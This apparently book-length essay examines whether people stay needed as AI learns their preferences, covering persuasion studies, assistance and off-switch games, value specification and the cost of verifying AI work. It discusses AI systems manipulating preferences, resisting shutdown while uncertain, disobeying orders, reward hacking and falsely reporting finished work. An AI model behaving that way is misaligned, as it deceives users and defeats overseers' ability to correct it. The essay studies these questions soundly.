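An AI that helps people form their preferences can also push those preferences in a direction that suits the AI or its owner. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when developers treat preferences as fixed even though the AI can change them. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it supports her bad diet. Alice is truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

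In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would come to want more if an AI showed him some. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100. If the AI maximizes his total satisfaction, as felt at each moment, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, because the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third. If only his final opinion counts, the AI comes out ahead after a single exposure. Carroll and colleagues compare this second case to training chatbots on people's ratings, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

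The AI could instead serve the preferences Bob started with. It would then leave him alone. But if he had already believed the theories, it would pull him back whenever he began to doubt them. Serving someone's original preferences can also make him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to hate.

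Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI. They find that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The most careful objective lets the AI act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as what would happen if the AI did nothing, so in Bob's case the AI must do nothing.

We can't distinguish manipulation from education by the numbers alone. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child dreads at first and later loves, the mathematics stays the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

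Fourati and colleagues think an AI can't avoid influencing targets that form in conversation with it. They count this influence as manipulation when it undermines a person's ability to recognize, inspect, contest or redirect it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes giving people reasons they can examine and reject from deceiving them. By either test, Rosa's AI may suggest armchairs, but it may not deceive her about why it is suggesting the ones its owner sells. Fourati and colleagues also warn of "target collapse", in which people who could have developed different tastes end up with similar ones because an AI showed them all the same few options.

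### How far AI can move people

The danger depends on how persuasive AI is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. After hours of paid preparation, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by an average of 8.3 points. AI moved ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When they tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21.

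AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than coached debaters. More worryingly, people could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation. But the effects faded, and five to ten months later AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

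Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot, which for some of them quietly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

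The hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument. The others mostly got a brief remark in a conversation about something else. Even so, people in the hidden-persuasion group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The result fits the argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) that the strong effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

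This is reassuring about politics, which people seldom raise with a chatbot, but less so about Rosa, who has come to the AI to discuss the thing it could influence. In another experiment, closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favorable picture and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

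This kind of influence extends to how people spend money. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their budgets. The assistant generally advised them to cut back. The conversations changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending.

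None of these experiments tested whether an AI can create a new taste. People who haven't made up their minds may be easier to persuade. Velez and colleagues found some sign that open persuasion worked better on people whose views started near the middle, though the pattern depended on how they analyzed the data. If an AI can steer Rosa while her preference is forming, her approval of the final picture is weak evidence that the AI served her well.

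Rules about honesty would only partly help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, but telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead. That instruction would protect Rosa less, because a picture of an imaginary café contains no claim that could be false. The AI could still steer her by choosing which pictures to show.

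## How the value of asking humans changes as AI learns

Most requests to an AI are less open than Rosa's, because the person already has preferences the AI can ask about. But each answer leaves the AI with less to ask next time. If people have a role only because they know something about their wants that AI doesn't, that role will last only as long as AI has more to learn from them and the answers are worth the trouble of getting.

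### Machines that don't know their own goal

Researchers study this problem with assistance games. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a game in which a person and a robot act in the same world and both receive the person's reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Because they share the reward, she benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, even though nobody programmed these behaviors.

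*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the example of a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. Only the person knows which shape she wants, and the robot revises its estimate after each block she places. If the two shapes call for different first moves, the robot can learn which one she wants from her first block.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped develop these games, built a general approach to AI on them. According to Quanta Magazine, his three principles are that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should initially be uncertain what those preferences are, and that its ultimate source of information about them should be human behavior. The word "initially" implies that the uncertainty will shrink.

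In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examined when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off. They proved that if the person chooses well, waiting is never worse for the machine than the other two options, and is better when the machine is unsure whether she would approve.

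### What an answer is worth

In Quanta's example, a robot considers booking an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Let U be what the booking is worth to her, with 0 for doing nothing. If the robot decides alone, it books the room when the average of U is positive and otherwise does nothing, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). If it asks and Harriet answers correctly, it books only when U is positive, so it can expect E[max(U, 0)]. The value of asking is the difference:

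E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's estimate of U ranges from −40 to 60, with an average of 10. If all values are equally likely, Harriet would refuse 40% of the time, and a refusal would save her 20 on average, so asking is worth 8.

Now suppose that U follows a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how unsure the robot is. The value of asking becomes

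σφ(μ/σ) − μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ)),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a mean of 1, the results are as follows.

| Standard deviation | Chance that Harriet would refuse | Value of asking | Worth asking at a cost of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | No |

When the robot's uncertainty falls to a quarter, the value of asking falls to about a hundredth. The original theorem assumes that asking causes no loss, but a question takes some of Harriet's time and delays the booking. If that loss is 0.05, the robot stops asking once the standard deviation drops below about 0.85. It will still make mistakes after that. At a standard deviation of 0.8, the robot books the room without asking, even though there is an 11% chance that Harriet doesn't want it.

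Whether the robot ever stops asking depends on how much of its uncertainty it can remove by learning. Part of U may be the same on every trip, such as how much Harriet likes comfort. Another part may vary, such as whether she plans to be out all day. The robot can learn the first part from her past answers, but not the second. Suppose it has learned that such rooms are worth 1 to her on average. If their worth varies between trips with a standard deviation of 0.6, asking is worth 0.01 and the robot never asks again. If the standard deviation is 1, asking is worth 0.08, so the robot should keep asking before every trip.

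Developers could keep a robot asking people what they want by making it less sure of the answers than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A company that did this would sell a worse assistant than competitors that didn't.

### When people answer wrongly

So far Harriet has always answered correctly. Suppose instead that the booking would do her either some good or an equal amount of harm, that the robot is right to book with probability p, which is above one half, and that Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e. Letting her decide is better only if

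1 − p > e,

that is, if the robot is more likely to be wrong than she is. As with the specification of a large project, this is a test of absolute advantage.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. Adults also give unreliable answers to some questions. Abdel Haq and colleagues' estimates imply that people's choices between life stories match their settled preferences about 85% of the time. If wrongly picking either option were equally bad, an AI that was 90% sure of someone's preference wouldn't benefit from one more such answer, because even a contrary answer shouldn't change its decision.

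In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that treats a person's orders as evidence of what she wants. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones for her. When she made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn, but she eventually gained more from its disobedience.

### Nothing left to ask

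Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that uncertainty is a poor basis for keeping AI under human control, because a machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. The LessWrong article *updated deference* explains this "problem of fully updated deference".

Suppose an AI thinks two theories of what people want are equally likely. Acting on the right one is worth 100 and acting on the wrong one is worth nothing, so a guess is worth 50 on average. If people could achieve 70 by themselves, an AI that could only guess or defer would let them switch it off. But if it can stay on, find out which theory is right and then act, it can expect nearly 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a similar limit to their own result,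 which assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information.

In an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Russell replied by arguing that an AI should start with very open beliefs about what people want and gradually approach the truth, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. It could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. If they had ruled out the exact truth but allowed something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

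Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops looking for evidence when more evidence is no longer worth the time and resources needed to get it, which can happen long before the AI is certain. He expects that an AI using any learning rule people can now write down will still be far from human values when it stops looking. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody could correct.

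The table supports Yudkowsky about when questions stop, since even a small penalty for asking ends them while the robot still has a 2% chance of being wrong. Russell's answer makes stopping less dangerous but no less likely. Who is right about the danger hardly matters to the claim that people's knowledge gives them a lasting role. An AI that has learned the truth no longer needs that knowledge, and one that has settled on something false still needs it but has no reason to ask.

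Milli and colleagues found that the second case can arise when a robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Their robot then obeyed her less than it should have. If the model included extra things she didn't care about, the robot obeyed her more. They suggest having a robot follow every order for a while, checking whether the orders fit its model, and having it go on obeying if they don't. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows more generally that a robot with a programming error in its starting beliefs or its model of rewards may never learn the truth and may ignore an instruction to shut down.

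*The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that in assistance games, the AI is uncertain which utility function a person has but assumes she has one. If some of her values can't be compared on a single scale, as Helen's couldn't, the AI could ask her every question the game allows and still misunderstand her.

### What could keep AI uncertain

In the original assistance game, θ never changes, so the AI can eventually finish learning it. But what people want does change, and Russell told Quanta that this is one of the two main challenges for his approach.

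Suppose Harriet tells her assistant that a weekly order of fresh fish is worth 1 to her, and that this value then drifts at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 a week. After t weeks the assistant's uncertainty is 0.1√t, which reaches 0.85 after about 72 weeks. If it considers only the next order, it should then ask again, since there is a 12% chance that she no longer wants the fish. It should ask sooner if it also counts the later orders that her answer would improve. If her taste drifted twice as fast, it would have to ask four times as often, about every 18 weeks. Changing wants therefore produce a steady but slow flow of questions, and the assistant may not need to ask at all if it can see that she has started throwing the fish away.

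New people are another steady source of uncertainty, as children grow up and newcomers sign up. But an assistant that has served millions of others already knows something about what a newcomer is likely to want. If it knows that people like the newcomer value the fish at 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, asking isn't worth 0.05, so it sends the fish without asking. About one newcomer in ten will get something they don't want and have to complain. The more an AI knows about people in general, the fewer questions it needs to ask each new person, which hurts people with unusual tastes most.

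When a new situation arises, such as a new medical treatment, AI will need to ask people a burst of questions because old records are a poor guide. But many people face the same situation at once, so a few of them can answer for the rest. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share of a town or a continent would approve. Answering could be paid work, but only for a small panel at a time.

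Facts that only the person knows are harder to replace. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on just one of the two, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

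If the AI always asks permission, the woman's best rule is to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, for an average gain of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. If she could tell the AI which system she has, it would run only code that fits, and the average would rise to 2. The AI needs to know which system she has rather than get her permission, and it might find that out by reading the version number itself. Garber and colleagues prove that, in their model, an AI that observes everything the person observes never needs to defer to her.

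An AI can read a version number and may be able to read Harriet's calendar, but it can't as easily tell that her back hurts this morning or that she would rather avoid a certain colleague at breakfast. Facts like these might change her hotel preferences from trip to trip, and they are the best reason to expect that the AI will keep asking her some questions indefinitely. The number of questions depends on how much of her life she lets the AI observe.

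### Knowledge of time and place

Economists have debated how far anyone can collect such facts in one place. In the 1930s and 1940s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no single mind ever has the necessary information. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ships or trucks are about to travel half empty. The people who have it often can't write it down or pass it on in time, so Hayek concluded that they should make the decisions that depend on it.

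Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this conclusion in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that others can copy, and it lets one decision-maker process far more data than a human mind can. Their example is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. If only a manager can know what her neighborhood likes, the chain does best when she owns the café, because she then has more reason to learn. If AI can pass her knowledge on, central ownership is certain to be better when

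λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of cafés, K is how many headquarters can track, λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the yield of a manager's effort, and α is the share of that effort's yield she could get on her own. With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, coordination has to multiply the yield by 2.4 if headquarters can track only half the cafés, but by 1.2 if AI lets it track them all.

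Companies began moving such decisions to headquarters long before current AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to set when each store mixed dough, which varieties it emphasized and when it handed out free samples. Managers who had once judged what their customers wanted now followed the system's plan.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that machines may always struggle to learn some things perfectly, including human preferences. They also note that predictions work less well for people with unusual tastes. But they expect the human advantage to shrink to ever rarer cases as AI gets more data and learns more from each example.

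Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Much of a café chain's expertise, in marketing and supply for instance, is at headquarters. If AI gave the owner of one café the same expertise, she could leave the chain and make her own decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that AI must centralize business. It is less relevant to whether AI will need to ask people what they want, because the owner's AI can study her customers just as well as the chain's AI can.

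Customers also supply much of this knowledge by shopping, without answering any questions. A shopkeeper might once have been the only one who knew of a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart's headquarters can now find it in sales data.

People may also come to know less about their own circumstances. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a society in which people learn about their own situation through effort, and this effort also adds to what the community knows. AI advice tailored to someone's situation replaces some of this effort. If Harriet no longer compares hotels herself, she may become worse at saying which one suits her. The robot would then stay uncertain for longer, but her answers would do less to reduce that uncertainty.

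### Goals missing from the list

Human instructions nearly always leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show that these omissions can do unlimited harm unless people keep correcting the instructions. In their model, people care about several things that compete for limited resources, but tell a machine to increase only some of them.

One of their examples is a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and add the four together to judge how well the site is doing. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designers tell a machine to increase the first two, which are easier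 to measure. The total rises to 20, the highest possible, when all four reach 5. But the machine carries on until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14, lower than at the start.

The harm in this example has a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, whichever goals people leave out, the harm has no limit if the neglected things can keep getting worse and if pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad.

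Two newer papers suggest that the danger depends on how people write the instructions. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in a goal, however small, allows a catastrophic version of that goal. But that version is contrived, and if the conditions on the goal are strict, the most natural versions are likely to be good. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that nobody knows how to write down everything people want from a self-driving car. It proposes many partial standards, each with a level that counts as good enough. On the video site, such a level could mark the point at which the machine had raised revenue enough.

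Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people keep updating the list, so that it always contains what they currently care about most. They prove that this improves matters at each step if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too much between updates. A machine that works ten times as fast therefore needs updates ten times as often. This is an unusual argument for a lasting human role, because it implies that more powerful AI needs more human input.

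But the updates can end. Once all four amounts on the video site reach 5, no new list can improve the total, so the designers can switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in a fixed world, people can reach the best possible state if they keep updating the list and the machine leaves everything not on it unchanged. People would then need to update the list only when the world or their wants changed. The machine in the model also learns nothing about people beyond the list they give it. An AI that had read millions of complaints about recommended videos could probably guess that the designers cared about well-being, and would need fewer corrections.

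### How few questions could remain

People already direct AI agents less often per task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff intervened less when using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Total interventions would have stayed the same if the number of sessions had grown by 64%, which is quite possible when AI use is growing fast.

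Anthropic also found, according to a summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, that people stop checking every step as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so in more than 40%, although they also interrupt it more often. When the work is at its most complex, Claude Code's own requests for clarification outnumber people's interruptions by more than two to one. Some of these questions are probably about technical details rather than what the user wants, but their frequency suggests that AI still has a good deal to ask people on hard tasks.

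For everyday wants, the flow of questions could become very small. If Harriet's assistant managed 100 matters like the fish order and asked about each one every 72 weeks, it would ask her about 1.4 questions a week, which would take her about 14 seconds at ten seconds a question. Matters that depend on how she feels that day would add more questions, perhaps several a day, but she could answer most of them in a word.

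It would still be worth asking about large decisions even when the AI was nearly sure of the answer. Making both the mean and the standard deviation of U 100 times as large also multiplies the value of asking by 100. At the lowest uncertainty in the table, that value rises from 0.004 to 0.42, well above the cost of 0.05. An assistant that was 98% sure Harriet wanted to sell her apartment should still ask her first. She might face a few dozen such decisions in her life, and like Rosa, she would not be paid for making them.

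## Knowing human values and acting on them

Suppose Harriet's assistant no longer needs to ask her what she wants. It knows she doesn't want to sell her apartment, but it might sell it anyway if its developers trained it to earn commissions, or if its training gave it some other aim that a sale would serve. Similarly, a good swindler may know what a widow wants better than her children do and still cheat her.

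An AI could know what people want without acting on it. Assistance games exclude this possibility because the machine is assumed to share the person's reward. Studies of how accurately AI predicts people's choices can't rule it out, because a prediction's accuracy doesn't depend on what the AI does with it. If it is harder to make an AI act on what people want than to make it know what they want, people could still have work to do after losing any advantage in knowing human values.

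### An old fear about wishes

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have long warned about machines that do what people ask for instead of what they mean. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until events match its user's instructions. The user's mother is inside a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its center. The device can satisfy this request by hurling her out. He has also told it to avoid any future in which he presses a regret button, but a burning beam falls on him before he can reach the button.

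Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had made specifying human values easier than MIRI expected. He distinguished this from understanding human values, since an AI that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. To specify them, developers need a function they can use to judge how good an outcome would be. Getting an AI to care about that function is a further problem.

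Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to supplying the function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what he intended, even when his wording was loose. He thought developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a standard for other systems. He considered GPT-4's judgment close to an average person's and was willing to bet that AI would soon match people at telling good outcomes from bad ones. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he left open how hard it would be to make an AI care.

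### What MIRI replied

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He worried about the complexity of human wishes because all of it has to get into the AI's goals, which is much harder than getting it into its predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful if anyone could build the machine, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can.

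Nate Soares, also of MIRI, pointed to his earlier paper on value learning, in which he warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He compared such a machine to people who know that evolution favored sex because it produces children but use contraception anyway. Soares guessed that more than 80% of the problem lay in aiming an AI at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds.

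Rob Bensinger, a third MIRI writer, asked what developers would gain by consulting an AI about values when they could already consult a person. Under Barnett's post, one commenter compared the proposal to dialing a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. Another objected that a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own reasoning. None of them suggested that being human would make the person's answers better.

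Soares went further and doubted that people can state what is worth pursuing in a form that a very powerful AI could safely use. People's approval is a good guide to what they value in ordinary cases, but he expected it to stop being one when such an AI pursued approval to extremes. He thought careful people could avoid this problem only indirectly, for example by aiming the AI at what people would conclude after reflection. His argument counts equally against using a language model's answers or a human supervisor's as the final standard.

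Barnett seems right that MIRI's writers once treated specifying human values as a serious difficulty. He quotes the article on fully updated deference, according to which a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value would probably solve the whole problem of identifying values, but nobody had made a formal proposal that survived. Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". But a chatbot that judges everyday cases about as well as an average person is far from a function that could safely guide a superintelligence through every possible future.

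Better understanding may also do less to give an AI good goals than it seems to. One commenter on Barnett's post argued that a model that understands the world better can describe both human values and rival goals more briefly. Suppose that describing what people value takes 1,000 bits and describing what they will rate highly takes 990. If both goals fit the training examples, and each extra bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, the second is 2^10 (about 1,000) times as likely. If a better model needs only 20 bits and 10, the gap is still 10 bits, so the odds are the same. Real training may not follow this rule exactly, so the example shows only that knowing human values needn't make an AI more likely to pursue them.

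It doesn't show that an AI will pursue something else, either. One reader asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 was only predicting people's preferences and had none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's view of the problem, replied that current models do care about what people want. But he doubted that a powerful AI would do so robustly, meaning that it would care about nothing else and would keep caring in new situations or when it pursued its goals much harder.

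The dispute is therefore about how reliably an AI will act on human values, since both sides assume it will know them. Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* continues this debate by criticizing a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is part of a series on how people could control the motivations and options of AI systems well enough to use their labor. Barnett's evidence makes it less likely that people will keep a lead in specifying ordinary values. MIRI's replies give people a different reason to stay involved: they may not be able to trust a system even if it specifies those values perfectly well.

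### Smith's second argument

Smith reaches a similar conclusion without expecting disaster. He can imagine an AI that anticipates people's every need, but thinks it would probably have goals of its own. Some would come from reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on its target without doing what people wanted. Others would come from greater independence. For example, someone might ask a very capable agent for a video game and find that it had begun running large experiments on people to gather material.

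Smith also worries about speed. People's needs last for months or years, while an AI finishes a long human task in minutes. If an assistant works 50 times as fast as a person, six months of managing Harriet's affairs equals 25 years of human work, and it has to stick to the same aims throughout.

His best evidence comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reports that current systems oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. When Greenblatt had other AIs review the work, the reviewers often cut corners too. A model that falsely claims to have finished presumably knows that its user wanted the job done, so it seems to be failing to act on what it knows. This behavior is weaker evidence that AI has goals in the sense of lasting plans, because training that rewards work for looking good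 could produce it in a system with no such goals.

Smith's argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because an AI with persistent faults would also need someone to check it, and he expects that any second AI checking it would need checking too. In Xu and colleagues' hiring experiment, models favored résumés they had written over equally good ones written by people or other models. Against human-written résumés, this self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% across major commercial and open-source models.

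An employer who used one of these models to screen applicants would partly be selecting people who had used the same model to write. If asked, the models would probably answer that who wrote a résumé shouldn't matter when the content is equally good, yet they still favor their own writing in their ratings, so ignorance of what employers want is an unlikely explanation. The preference also isn't much like a goal, because nothing suggests that the models were trying to get anyone hired.

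Xu and colleagues found ways to cut the bias by about half. Smith points out that people had to decide they didn't want it. But they need to decide that only once, and a single instruction could then apply to every model and vacancy. Finding such biases, however, could take lasting effort. Smith mentions another bias, which Adam Kucharski found when he gave an AI invented data to interpret and it reported common stereotypes about Americans and the British.

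A human checker doesn't necessarily end the regress. If Harriet hires someone to supervise her assistant, the supervisor may want to go home early or may take a commission from a buyer, and then she needs someone to watch the supervisor. The regress stops only with Harriet, because her aims can't differ from her own. So Smith's argument establishes a role for the person the AI serves, but it supports hiring human checkers only if people are more trustworthy than AI or at least go wrong in different ways.

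Smith gives one reason to trust people more. A scientist who publishes invented results can lose her career, so she has a strong incentive to check what an AI wrote under her name. Society also has much more experience holding people accountable for their work than holding AIs accountable. However, the incentive to check doesn't enable her to spot a well-made fake, and Smith himself expects AI-generated fraud in science to become very hard to detect.

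### What checking costs

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini and colleagues explain why such work might become scarce and well paid. They give each task a cost to automate, which falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, and a cost to verify, which depends on people's time and on how long they must wait for results. People don't read much faster each year, so the cost to verify falls slowly. So the set of tasks AI can do grows faster than the set people can afford to check, and they call the difference the measurability gap.

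The two costs divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Early AI products such as chatbots and image generators mostly fell in the safe industrial zone, because a user can judge a short answer or a picture in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks with more at stake, more of its work moves out of that zone.

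Suppose an AI drafts contracts for people who are selling their homes, at $4 each. A clerk who earns $50 an hour needs an hour to check that a contract does what the seller wanted. If the AI's price falls 13-fold in a year, the cost of a checked contract falls only from $54 to $50.31, nearly all of it the clerk's pay. She can check eight contracts a day, which is a tenth of the AI's work if it drafts 80 a day and a hundredth if it drafts 800.

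Catalini and colleagues conclude that income will move to people who can check AI's work, and to those who will insure it or take responsibility when it goes wrong. This is a better argument that people will be paid than their knowledge of their own wants, because the clerk is checking on someone else's behalf. She earns money because customers will pay more for a contract they can rely on.

But the firm may prefer not to hire her. Suppose 5% of unchecked contracts contain a serious mistake, which does $2,000 of harm. The firm bears $600 of this and the seller bears the rest. Skipping the check saves the firm $50 a contract and costs it $30 on average, so it skips the check, even though the total harm averages $100 a contract. Catalini and colleagues call such hidden harm a "Trojan Horse" externality. They want liability laws that make firms pay for it, and public investment in better ways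 of checking.

With full liability, the firm in the example would check every contract if more than 2.5% of them contained a serious mistake. Below that rate, the $50 check would cost more than the harm it prevented. The clerk's job therefore depends on how often the AI makes serious mistakes and how much harm they cause, rather than on whether she knows sellers better than the AI does.

Catalini and colleagues regard even the human advantage in setting direction as provisional. They criticize economic models that reserve judgment for people, such as those of Agrawal and colleagues, arguing that AI systems that plan, act and learn by themselves increasingly acquire judgment too. They also suggest that intuition may be just the brain processing information that nobody has yet found a way to record compactly. If so, people have an advantage only where nobody has yet turned the relevant experience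 into data, and machines will eventually catch up there too. For now, Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" in which people define the intent, machines do the work, and people check the result and take responsibility for it.

Catalini and colleagues think this arrangement is unstable because it uses up the expertise it needs. Like Gan, they expect that automating junior work will leave fewer people able to check that work later. Meanwhile, experienced staff record what they know as data, which developers use to train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues also treat alignment as maintenance that never finishes. In their view, an AI drifts from what people intended unless people keep steering it, and the effort required grows with the measurability gap.

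All of this assumes that checking takes human time. If AI could check AI reliably, the cost of verifying would fall along with the cost of automating, and the clerk would lose her job even under strict liability. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI checkers create false confidence, because different systems tend to miss the same errors.

In the contract example, suppose an AI checker catches 90% of the serious mistakes. If its misses are unrelated to the errors it is checking for, the share of faulty contracts falls from 5% to 0.5%, and a second such checker reduces it to 0.05%. But suppose half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that all the AIs share, so no checker catches them. One checker then leaves 2.75% of contracts faulty, two leave about 2.53%, and adding more never brings the rate below 2.5%.

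A clerk who catches only half of all mistakes could therefore be worth more than a second AI that catches nine tenths of the mistakes it is able to see. She needn't be a better judge than the AI, as long as her errors are different. But her advantage shrinks if she learns her trade from AI, or if developers build systems whose faults have less in common. We would have to measure how large it is now, because we can't work that out from the model alone. The self-preference that Xu and colleagues found does at least show that AI models don't judge their own work the way an independent reader would.

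### A committee that needn't meet

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed combining human and AI oversight, hoping that the two together would give a more reliable signal than either could alone. A critic objected that people disagree with one another and contradict themselves, so developers should teach AI a notion of human values that is robust to this. The critic argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system like any other, so an AI that predicts it accurately can use the predicted verdict as feedback without the committee having to meet.

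Sophie Bridgers, answering for the DeepMind researchers, asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. She thought people would have to provide some input to find out, though not necessarily by rating answers one at a time. If the AI proved accurate, people could do less, but they would still need to monitor it because values change and the system might drift.

The critic has the stronger case about knowledge. If a real committee considered 300 proposals picked at random and the AI predicted every verdict correctly, one could be 95% confident that it was wrong about fewer than 1% of proposals of the same kind. Those 300 meetings would be enough whether the AI went on to make a thousand such decisions or a billion. The committee would have to meet again from time to time as values changed, just as Harriet would have to be asked new questions, but this would take a tiny fraction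 of the work of reviewing every decision.

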